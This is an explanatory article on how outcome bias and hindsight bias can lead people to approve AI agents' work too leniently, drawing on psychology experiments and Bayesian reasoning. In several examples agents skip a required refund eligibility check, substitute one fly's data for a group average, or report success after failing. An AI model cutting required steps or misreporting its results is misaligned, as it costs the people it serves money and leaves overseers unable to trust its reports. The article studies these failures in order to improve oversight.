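# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging the reported work of AI agents

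## The two biases and where they enter the approval of agent runs

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It takes a goal in plain language, works out the steps and carries them out with tools, for example by searching, editing files, running code or moving money. An agent run is one such task, from the request to the agent's final report. Usually a person, the approver, has to accept or reject the work, and mostly does so after the run has ended. By then the approver knows, or thinks they know, how it turned out.

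That knowledge can distort judgement in two ways that psychologists have studied since the 1970s and 1980s. In outcome bias, people rate the same decision higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. In hindsight bias, people who know a result see it as more predictable than it was beforehand. Most of the research is about people judging other people. For agent runs, the question is whether an approver who sees a success judges the risky or careless work behind it too leniently.

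This matters in practice because many developers now delegate work to agents. In a large 2025 survey of developers, 31% reported using AI agents; in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports its own survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of those who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. People who cannot read everything have to rely on something else, most obviously the result.

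### What the approver sees, and when

A finished run leaves a product (such as a code change, a data file or a message to a customer), a final report or summary from the agent, often a set of test results, and a trace. The trace is the step-by-step record of tool calls, their results and the agent's stated reasons. It gives the most direct view of how the agent worked, but it tends to be far longer than anything else the run leaves.

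*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to settle it. Research tasks run much longer. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and engineers whose runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. It describes a typical case in which a researcher returns the next morning to find that the agent has processed over 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. During the run, the agent also adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. The researcher can ask for a summary, but a summary is most useful to people who already know what they want to ask about. Evidence of a choice like that threshold is scattered across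 messages, tool results and intermediate files, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Approvers tend to see an agent's result first and its trace later, if at all. Passi and Singh watched this happen in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds of each fly and then averaging across the group. It delivered a file with values inside the accepted tolerance, and the scientists at first believed that it had succeeded. When they went back over the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that its speeds happened to be close to their average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The case shows that an approver starts with a result that looks successful, before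 reading how the agent produced it. It is not an instance of either bias, because the team checked the steps and judged the method wrong.

Developers also report checking an agent's output more often than its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines and 38% rely on automated tests, while only 20% log or audit what the agent did. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

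### A refund without its check

The written procedure for a customer-support agent that handles refunds requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, and only then pay the authorised amount and reply. A customer requests a refund on an order that is due one at full price. The agent skips the eligibility check but completes every other step. Because the order was in fact eligible, the amount is correct, and the customer receives the same reply, word for word, that a proper run would have produced. This case comes from a simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test automated reviewers. Nothing in the system stops the agent from skipping the check, because the payment tool works without it. If the return period had expired, the same steps would have paid out money that the company did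 not owe.

Two words need fixed meanings here. The process is how the agent did the work, judged by what was known and permitted at the time. The outcome is how the work turned out, luck included. Either can be good or bad, which makes four combinations:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process | The agent checks eligibility, the order qualifies, the customer gets the right refund | The agent checks, but the order record is out of date and the company pays money it does not owe |
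| Flawed process | **The agent skips the check and the order happens to qualify** | The agent skips the check, the order does not qualify and the company loses the money |

The bold cell is the one at issue. If the flaw is that the agent broke a rule it had to follow, as it did here, the run is a corrupt success.

The quality of an agent's process and the quality of its outcome can differ in actual runs, though how much depends on who measures them and how. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological images, scored both and found a weak correlation of 0.29 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none at all). When a human expert scored the process of 20 runs, the correlation disappeared, and five runs with nearly worthless results still got process scores of 0.74 to 0.82. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.466, but also describes a "lucky pass" in which an agent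 got a perfect task score after eight turns of irrelevant searches, with a process score of 0.38. Those searches wasted time but broke no rule. These figures show that a good result is an unreliable sign of good work, but they don't measure how often agents get good results by doing something they were not allowed to do.

### What the two biases are

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) looked for cases in which a result sways people's rating of a decision but has no bearing on the decision's quality. A good outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a process that the judge cannot see, so letting a result change the rating is outcome bias only when the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. According to Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, an unbiased judge would use only the information that the decision-maker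 had at the time.

Lewis and Simmons (2020) note that people judge unwise decisions positively when the results are positive. This matters most for approvers of agent work, but discussions of outcome bias often focus on sensible decisions that turn out badly, such as an operation after which the patient dies. As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

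Hindsight bias concerns probability instead of quality. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as seeing an event, once it is known, as easier to predict than it really was beforehand. Their example is a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president and who, after the election, puts that same August chance at 80% or more. They distinguish three levels:

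- memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), where people misremember their own earlier forecast;
- inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world;
- foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own powers of prediction.

An approver who made no forecast before the run has none to misremember, so the parts of hindsight bias that matter most in approving agent work are inevitability and foreseeability. Inevitability may be a particular concern because Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is greater when a better story connects events to their result. An agent's final report is often such a story, with the abandoned attempts and guesses left out. Applying their result to agent reports is an inference from general psychology, not a finding about agents.

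A company can still learn from results. If a hundred refunds without a check have all gone through, it may reasonably ask whether it needs the check. According to Roese and Vohs, using knowledge of results for present and future choices is ordinary learning, but it is an error to grade a past decision by facts that nobody had at the time.

### Two routes from the outcome to the verdict

Hindsight bias can feed into the evaluation of a decision, but an outcome can also change that evaluation without touching anybody's sense of the odds. Baron and Hershey drew the two routes in a small diagram, here redrawn with one route to a line:

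```
outcome ------------------------------> evaluation of the decision
outcome ---> judged probability ------> evaluation of the decision
```

Suppose that one refund request in ten at this desk is ineligible and that a typical refund is $80. Paying without the eligibility check then costs the company an expected 0.10 × $80 = $8 per request. When the approver opens the trace and notices that the check is missing, they already know that the order qualified.

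Along the lower route, the success lowers the approver's estimate of how often orders like this one go wrong, perhaps to one in fifty. The expected loss shrinks to $1.60, and the skipped check now seems a small risk, hardly worth a rejection. Along the upper route, the approver keeps the estimate of one in ten and would even agree that the agent ran an $8 risk for no reason, but still marks the run as good because no money was lost. Baron and Hershey suggest why this might happen. Judging decisions by their results is a useful rule of thumb that people apply too widely, and a result also draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death during an operation brings the risk of surgery to mind, and a satisfied customer might likewise bring to mind the speed of the reply.

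The two routes need different remedies. Telling the approver the true rate of ineligible requests could correct the estimate of one in fifty, but it wouldn't help someone who already accepted that rate.

In 1988 there was evidence for only part of the diagram. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had shown in 1975 that people judge an outcome more probable once they know it happened. Baron and Hershey set out to show the direct effect by telling their subjects the probabilities. They thought hindsight bias would probably also distort evaluations, and that the two effects could add up, but noted that nobody had yet shown such a distortion from hindsight bias.

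Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, later measured both routes in one experiment. Their 169 participants read about a farmer who expects no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens for the farm's workers. Half read that the river stayed low, and half that it flooded the lodgings and killed three people. Those who read about the flood blamed the farmer more. In the statistical analysis, this effect ran through the judged probability of a flood and the farmer's apparent negligence, with no significant direct effect left over. For punishment, however, about two-thirds of the outcome's effect was direct.

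An approver's verdict both grades how the agent worked and decides what happens to the work, so both routes may operate. Kneer and Skoczeń inferred the routes from the pattern of people's answers and did not manipulate each step separately. They also compared judgments after a flood with judgments after an uneventful year, so we cannot tell whether the flood made people harsher or the uneventful year made them more lenient. Separating these effects requires a no-outcome control group, which judges the same decision without learning how it ended.

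### Missed errors and automation bias

Both routes in the refund example assume that the approver knows about the missing check, but many approvers would not. Someone who reads only the reply to the customer sees nothing wrong with it, so they approve because they don't know about the flaw, not because they discount it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) documents this kind of failure among 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and looked at outputs, but neither gave them the evidence they needed to find a silent defect, an error that leaves the visible checks passing. Omissions are especially easy to miss. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), which used language models as the reviewers, found that a view of the changed code alone shows what the agent altered but cannot show what it left out. Given only that view, one small model accepted all nine of the real omissions in one test set.

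A high approval rate for flawed but successful runs is therefore weak evidence of outcome bias. A study has to establish that the approvers saw the flaw and would have judged it more severely without the good result. The case is harder to classify when an approver never opens the trace because the run succeeded. The outcome has then affected the search for flaws rather than the weight given to one. Under the definitions above, this is a missed error, although the good result helped cause it. Advice on how to weigh a flaw will not help an approver who has not found it.

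Automation bias is the tendency to accept something because a machine produced it. It can look much like outcome bias from outside, and experience with agents may strengthen it. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. The difference is whether the verdict depends on who did the work or on how it turned out. If a human clerk skipped the same eligibility check with the same good result, an approver with only automation bias would be stricter, while one with only outcome bias would be as lenient as before. If the agent skipped the check and the order turned out to be ineligible, an approver with outcome bias would judge the identical steps more harshly.

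Approval without close review also differs from outcome bias in its timing. Agents often stop in the middle of a task to ask permission for a step, and 64% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Trust in the machine, fatigue or a string of earlier successes might explain that, but the outcome of the run cannot, because the run has not finished when the developer approves the step.

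## When a good outcome is fair evidence about the process

An approver who thinks better of a run because it ended well is not always making a mistake. It depends on what else the approver knows about how the agent worked. Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision into three classes:

- actor information, which only the decision-maker has, at the time of the decision;
- judge information, which only the evaluator has, at the time of the evaluation;
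- joint information, which both have.

The decision-maker could not know the outcome when deciding, so the outcome cannot make the decision itself any better or worse. Baron and Hershey allow that it can still help a judge who lacks information, in two ways. A judge who doesn't know what odds the decision-maker had in view can infer something about them from the outcome. The judge can also learn about the odds in similar cases. In their example, a deck has an unknown share of red cards, and drawing a red one is a reason to raise the estimate of that share. With an ordinary deck, reshuffled after each draw, the judge already knows that half the cards are red and learns nothing from the draw. This kind of learning works across a series of similar decisions and has no bearing on a single one.

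In an agent run, the agent is the actor and the approver is the judge. A full trace turns most of the actor information, which only the agent had, into joint information, which both have. If an approver has read in the trace that a refund agent skipped the eligibility check, the order's eligibility is no evidence that the agent checked.

An approver who has only a summary, such as "refund paid, customer notified", can't tell from it whether the agent checked that the order was eligible. But an agent that checks will handle nearly every request correctly, while one that skips the check will go wrong whenever an order is ineligible, so a correct refund is some evidence that the agent checked. Baron and Hershey think judging by outcomes is most useful when the actor knows much that the judge does not, as here, and especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators.

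Many approvers probably fall somewhere in between. A researcher who comes back in the morning to 166 reports has the trace, but it isn't really joint information unless they read it. The agent's stated reasons may also be incomplete.

Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, makes a related distinction for courts between finding the facts of a decision and judging the decision given those facts. Wittlin holds that an outcome is relevant only to finding the facts. In one case Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The appeals court majority called the absence of a weapon irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it. Dissenting judges answered that it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account.

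An agent's summary is a bit like that officer's account. If the agent reports that it verified an order's eligibility and the order turns out to be ineligible, the approver has a reason to doubt the report. But once the approver has seen in the trace that the check is missing, they no longer need the outcome to tell whether the agent did the check. They still have to judge whether skipping it was acceptable, and on Wittlin's view the outcome is irrelevant to that judgment.

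For some rules, the outcome is not evidence even about the facts. Wittlin notes that this can happen when a rule serves an interest other than better results, such as autonomy. Suppose the refund agent has to ask customers before it opens their old messages. The refund comes out the same whether or not the agent asked, so a correct refund is not evidence that it did.

### How much one clean run is worth

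Fair evidence can still be very weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives its strength:

```
odds after the outcome = odds before x likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this outcome if the process was bad
                   / chance of this outcome if the process was good
```

A ratio of 1 means the outcome provides no evidence. Wittlin illustrates the rule with an imaginary world in which half of all decisions are bad, 75% of good decisions turn out well and 75% of bad ones turn out badly. In that world, a single good outcome cuts the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to 25%.

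Reckless work by agents may be quite unlike this, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. Suppose that 20% of runs use a reckless process that causes harm 5% of the time, and that the rest use a careful one that causes harm 0.5% of the time. These figures are invented, but the pattern they produce holds whenever harm is rare under both processes. In 1,000 runs they give:

| | Reckless runs | Careful runs | Share that were reckless |
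|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Runs that end cleanly | 190 | 796 | 19.3% |
| Runs that end in harm | 10 | 4 | 71.4% |

One clean ending multiplies the odds of recklessness by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955. An approver who began with a 20% estimate of recklessness should end at about 19.3%, which is practically no change. Halving the odds takes about 15 clean runs, and the chance of recklessness is then still 11%. The calculation assumes that the agent is either careful on every run or reckless on every run, and that the approver doesn't know which. If the agent is careful on some runs and reckless on others, the earlier runs are weaker evidence about the run now awaiting approval.

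A harmful outcome is much stronger evidence about the process than a good one. One harmful outcome multiplies the odds of recklessness by ten, raising the approver's estimate of its probability from 20% to 71%. The legal cases in defenses of judging by results mostly concern accidents and losses, so an argument that a jury may learn from a derailment doesn't show that an approver may learn much from a run in which no harm occurred.

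Success is much stronger evidence that an agent is competent than that it is careful. Suppose that 20% of agents are weak and complete a task half the time, while the others complete it 90% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that an agent is weak by 0.5/0.9, which lowers the probability from 20% to 12.2%. A second success lowers it to about 7%. Success is informative here because weak agents fail often, whereas reckless agents rarely cause visible harm, so the absence of harm reveals little about whether an agent is reckless. An approver who concludes from a good result that the agent can do the job is therefore often reasoning well, but is wrong to be equally confident that the agent worked safely.

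The refund desk falls between these cases, though closer to the one where a good outcome is weak evidence. If one request in ten is ineligible, an agent that skips the eligibility check still gets nine in ten right, while an agent that checks gets practically all of them right. Suppose an approver who has seen only the summary starts with a 20% estimate that the agent skipped the check. One correct decision lowers that estimate to 18.4%.

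All of this assumes that the approver knows the run succeeded. Often they know only that the agent reported success, and agents sometimes report success after failing. Suppose weak and strong agents both report success after half of their failures. A strong agent then reports success 95% of the time and a weak one 75% of the time. A reported success lowers the chance that the agent is weak from 20% to only 16.5%, whereas a known success would lower it to 12.2%. If agents reported success after every failure, the report wouldn't change that chance at all.

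### Can hindsight be rational?

Baron and Hershey later criticized research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that it had found a bias. Their rule (Hershey and Baron, 1992) is that an outcome can be a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995) replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Even if bad decisions tend to end badly, it doesn't follow that a decision was bad because it ended badly.

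The reply is a good objection to treating an outcome as proof, but it doesn't apply to an approver who uses Bayes' rule, since the rule only shifts the odds according to the likelihood ratio. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether doing so is a bias. That seems right, but it doesn't help an approver decide how much weight to give a result.

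Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, states more exactly when a judge may use an outcome to infer what someone else knew. That person must have been in a position to know about the risk, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. The outcome then stands in for the missing information, so it adds nothing once the judge can get that information another way.

Sanchirico works through an example with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 75 red and 25 black balls, the other holds the reverse, and the experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin. Group 1 privately sees one ball drawn from it. Group 2 doesn't, and should think it equally likely that Group 1 saw red or black. The experimenter puts the ball back and draws again in front of everybody, and this ball is red. Group 2 should now put the chance that Group 1 saw a red ball at 62.5%. So it is rational to revise one's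 view of what others knew after a later event, but the revision is modest even with urns this different. For an approver, the agent's summary can meet Sanchirico's second condition because it may leave things out. If the approver has read the trace, that condition mostly no longer holds.

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, makes a bolder claim, which applies even when a reviewer has read the full trace. Part of the argument resembles Sanchirico's. Outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people involved had, and evidence points to the truth more often than not, so the outcome is a clue to what that evidence was. But Hedden adds that people can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. In one example, someone analyzes data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance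 of cancer, and the other gives a 0.001 chance. If the person then gets cancer, that is a strong reason to think the first version was right.

This does apply to agent runs. Say an agent changes a live database without taking a backup. The approver reads every step and still can't tell whether such a change goes wrong once in 20 times or once in 200. The change succeeds, and Hedden is right that this favors the lower figure, but only slightly. An approver who thought the two figures equally likely should lower the chance of the higher one from 50% to 48.8%, which reduces the estimated risk of the change from 2.75% to 2.70%. Hedden's example is so forceful because its two candidate answers could hardly be further apart. Hedden also grants that people may change their views more than the evidence warrants, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as self-esteem.

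The blog post *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* extends the argument to people's views of their own earlier opinions. It argues that if someone is unsure how confident they were that an event would happen, and generally trusts their own judgment, they should raise their estimate of that confidence when it happens. One commenter objected that learning the answers to an exam doesn't entitle anyone to claim they "really" knew them at the time. According to the post, the shift is not rational for people who are certain what their earlier judgment was, for instance because they had clear evidence of the objective odds.

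That limit applies to a refund desk with good records. If the company knows that one request in ten is ineligible, one more eligible order shouldn't change that figure, just as one draw doesn't change what we know about an ordinary deck of cards. If the figure is only a rough estimate, the order may justify revising it. Suppose the estimate is worth about as much as having seen ten requests, one of them ineligible. One more eligible order lowers it to one in eleven. An approver who concludes from that order that the risk was only one in fifty has revised the estimate as much as 40 eligible orders in a row would justify.

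*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) argues, in reply to Hedden, that psychologists often already recognize both of Hedden's points, use them in their explanations and design studies around them, so ample evidence for the two biases remains. That claim has to be checked study by study, but Hedden's argument is not a reason to dismiss an experiment in which participants know the odds and only the outcome differs.

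Hedden warns that if hindsight often makes people's assessments more accurate, efforts to remove its influence may be counterproductive. Sanchirico has a similar worry that people may make too little rational use of outcomes, and that the bias may happen to make up the difference. For successful agent runs, the danger of hiding the outcome looks small. In the example of rare harm, an approver who never learned that the run ended without harm would have been off by less than one percentage point. Hiding a harmful outcome would cause a much larger error, since that outcome is strong evidence.

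### Rewarding results

Another defense of judging by results is based on how the judgment affects later decisions, not on what the outcome shows about the one being judged. Baron and Hershey accept a version of this defense for punishment, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew and serious consequences are a clue to negligence. Even when the judge does know what the person knew, a general rule of punishing worse results more heavily may set clearer precedents.

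*Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) describes judging by outcomes in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever has earned reward. In one example, a girl kills fish quickly to spare them a slow death. She succeeds 99% of the time and makes things worse the other 1%. If a success scores +1, a failure −1 and leaving the fish alone 0, her method averages 0.98 over many fish, so she will learn to keep using it, and nobody needs to ask what she intended. This works if the rewards match the real value of the results and there are enough repetitions. Tomasik recommends it for small, frequent actions where failure is not a big deal. Where people get only one or a few tries, and especially where failure would be disastrous, Tomasik would judge the action by its expected value beforehand. For example, the fact that the Cuban Missile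 Crisis did not end in nuclear war is a poor reason to approve of the decisions that led to it.

Agent work includes both repeated and one-off tasks. A company that processes thousands of small refunds can learn a lot from its losses if it counts them all. Migrating its only customer database produces a single outcome, so the company has nothing to average.

One reply from economics is that paying for results is a substitute for watching the work, and a poor one if the work is visible. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, cite economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that when effort is observable, contracts that depend on outcomes share risk badly and weaken the incentive to work hard. In their own experiment, participants acting as "agents" paid to improve a "principal's" chance of winning a prize, and principals could pay to punish them. The principals always saw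 exactly how much effort the agent had made. Those who also saw whether they had won still punished bad luck as severely as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When the experimenters hid the result until after the principals had decided on punishment, punishments responded twice as strongly to effort. An approver with a readable trace is in much the same position as these principals, although a trace is harder to read than a single number for effort.

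Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, argues that even when a judge uses outcomes perfectly rationally, they can skew the court's picture of how someone behaved and so distort the incentive to comply with the rules. Pelled would have courts disregard outcomes in most cases, with exceptions where an outcome could count either for or against the defendant, or where the law already gives people too little reason to comply. The first exception may well cover agent approval, since approvers see good outcomes as well as bad ones. Pelled's argument is therefore a weaker objection to using outcomes here than in court.

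Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, gives a model of a more direct problem, as part of the plan for an experiment. An agent chooses between two lotteries for a principal, and the principal then sees what both would have paid and decides whether to give a bonus. In one pair, with three equally likely states of the world, the payoffs in pence are:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
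|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 1,998 | 1,076 | 154 | 1,076 |
| Worse lottery | 109 | 1,953 | 1,031 | 1,031 |

The better lottery pays more on average, and its best, middle and worst prizes are each larger than the other lottery's. But the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states. A principal who rewards whichever choice turned out better will therefore reward the worse choice twice as often as the better one, even if they would have picked the better lottery themselves.

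This carries over to AI agents only if somebody uses the approver's verdict to shape later work, for instance to train the model, rewrite its instructions or choose between two agents. At the refund desk, that could do real damage. Suppose that skipping the eligibility check saves $1 in time and computing on each request and leads to the same result on nine requests in ten. On the tenth, the agent pays out $80 that the company doesn't owe. The shortcut costs the company an average of $7 more per request, but an approver who compares results one run at a time would prefer it 90% of the time.

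## Experiments that change only the outcome

To show that people give outcomes too much weight, an experimenter must first remove the good reasons for using them. The standard method is to describe one decision, state the odds, and make clear that the decision-maker knew nothing more than the reader does. The experimenter then writes a good and a bad ending, and participants rate the decision. The ending adds no information about the quality of the decision, so if the ratings differ, it has affected the participants' judgment.

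Researchers usually report the result as a single number:

```
outcome bias = mean rating after success - mean rating after failure
```

That number can be large because success makes people generous, because failure makes them harsh, or both. A no-outcome control group separates the two:

```
lift from success   = mean rating after success - mean rating with no outcome
penalty for failure = mean rating with no outcome - mean rating after failure
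outcome bias        = lift from success + penalty for failure
```

A good outcome can raise people's ratings of a decision, and a bad outcome can lower them. Only the first effect can mislead someone approving a successful agent run, but the best-known experiments mostly measure just the sum of the two.

### Medical decisions and gambles

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another, which was placed well apart from the first in the questionnaire. The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect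 and inexcusable), and the researchers reminded them in the instructions to judge the thinking behind the decision.

Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in the outcome. On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher after a success. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of the 140 comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. The physician's decision to operate on the heart averaged 0.85 (mildly correct) when the patient lived and −0.05 (about neutral) when he died.

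Baron and Hershey then asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but their ratings were 0.29 to 1.43 points higher after successes. So if an approver says they ignored the result, that is weak evidence that they did.

One pair showed no bias. In it, a physician ordered a test so inaccurate that the right treatment was the same whatever the result. The students rated this decision 1.15 when the patient was cured and 1.20 when he was not. This pair seems the closest of the seven to a flawed process. But the students rated ordering the test as correct, so they apparently hadn't noticed the flaw, and we can't learn from their ratings whether a good outcome leads people to excuse a flaw they have noticed.

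The second experiment tested the idea that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. Forty-one people rated similar cases on a scale from −30 to 30 and also rated how important various arguments for and against each decision were. The bias appeared again, at about 5 points for operations chosen by physicians, 4 for operations chosen by patients and 3.5 for decisions about testing. Good outcomes made the supporting arguments seem more important only when physicians chose the operation. Attention can therefore explain at most part of the bias, and Baron and Hershey could not say why it mattered only in those cases.

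Medical cases leave some room for doubt, because a reader may suspect that a real physician knew more than the description says. The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. Forty people rated choices like these on the same 60-point scale:

| Gamble taken | Alternative turned down | Rating after a win | Rating after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 |
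| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 |

The average gap was 9.9 points, about twice as large as in the medical cases. In three of the four gambles, the average participant thought the choice was right if it won and wrong if it lost.

Ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have paid. When someone took the certain $200, participants rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across four such comparisons, the safe choice was rated about 5 points lower when the risky one would have paid more. An agent might similarly lose credit for spending time on a check that turns out to be unnecessary, though that is an extrapolation from roulette.

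Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment addressed the possibility that many people simply use "bad decision" to mean a decision with a bad result. They asked 29 participants whether outcomes should count and excluded the ratings of those who thought they should. They also told participants that the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure, so a death could not be due to that physician's clumsy surgery. Successful decisions still scored 2.9 points higher. Participants also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and these predictions were 3.4 points higher after successes. The effect was small, and the two predictions were identical in 62% of the pairs. But companies rely on forecasts of competence when they decide how much an agent may do unsupervised, so even a small bias could affect decisions beyond the run under review.

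In the fifth experiment, 111 students from a class on decision-making gave something closer to an approval than a rating. Each student imagined that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card would win nothing. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. The students stated how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the classmate choose again. They answered once before learning anything about the classmate's choices and once after reading that the classmate had tried each deck once and had either won both times or lost both times.

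| Classmate's choices and results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

In the top two rows, the bias led students to prefer the worse decision-maker. A winning red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with that deck, and a losing black card is a reason to switch. The classmate who switched after losing therefore reasoned better than the one who switched after winning, but the students became more willing to trust the one who had won.

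### The bypass case with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect. Aiyer and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analysis, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, including what share of patients die from the operation and whether the operation in this case had succeeded. Ratings again ran from −3 to 3.

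| Who decided to operate | After success | After failure | Gap | Effect size d | Gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

These are large effects. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a d of 1.10 would mean about a 78% chance that a random person who read about the physician's success gives a higher rating than a random person who read about the failure. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

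The gaps are larger than in 1988, most likely because Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending, while Baron and Hershey asked each person about both. Someone who has just rated a successful operation and then reads about the same operation ending in a death can remember the first rating and repeat it, and many of the 1988 students said they had done so. Seeing both versions also shows people what the experimenter has changed, which encourages them to be consistent.

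Effect sizes from the two designs are not directly comparable, because researchers divide by a different standard deviation when the same person gives both ratings. The differences in raw points avoid that problem and show the same pattern. But the replication also used older participants, recruited online, and only one of the original cases. Aiyer and colleagues note that some studies of a related bias found larger effects when the same people judged both versions, so the explanation from memory is plausible but unproven. Outcome bias can still occur when people see both endings. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, found it within the same people in a sample of 409 Brazilians. They also found that people who were more susceptible to one bias were not similarly susceptible to others, so a general test of biased thinking may be a poor way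 to choose approvers.

Like the online participants, approvers usually see only one ending. They have no otherwise identical run that ended badly for comparison, so the larger estimates are probably more relevant, although they come from a single story about surgery.

One important difference from the original study is that most participants in the replication thought outcomes should count. In 1988, seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people said so, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64), though the estimate is imprecise because the group was so small (the reported interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others apparently thought that using the outcome was the right way to judge a decision,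 even when they knew the odds.

Participants were also more willing to rely on the outcome when it was good. They rated it as slightly more important to consider after a success than after a failure (4.44 against 4.20). About 21% of those who read about a success mentioned the outcome when explaining their ratings, compared with 12% of those who read about a failure. Those who read about a success also thought it more likely that most people would have chosen the operation. In an exploratory analysis, that belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias.

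### How much a known result changes the odds

All these experiments state the odds so that the outcome can't affect judgments by changing people's estimates of them. Experiments on hindsight bias leave the odds unstated and measure how much knowing the outcome changes those estimates. In Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 that had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different one, presented as what had really happened. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been on the evidence in the account. Students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not.

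This design includes a no-outcome control. It also shows that the effect doesn't depend on the ending being true, since at least three of the four groups had read a false one. In further versions, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or to estimate what others who didn't know it would say. They still gave the ending they knew too high a probability. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the bias arises when people don't realize how much observing an event has changed their view of the world.

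Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated, with 890 participants, the version in which people answer as if they did not know the ending, and found an average d of 0.60. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the entry on the original experiment in FORRT's public atlas of replications, also lists two failures. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between the estimates of people who knew the ending and those who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), who registered their plan in advance, concluded that the 1975 experiment has "low replicability".

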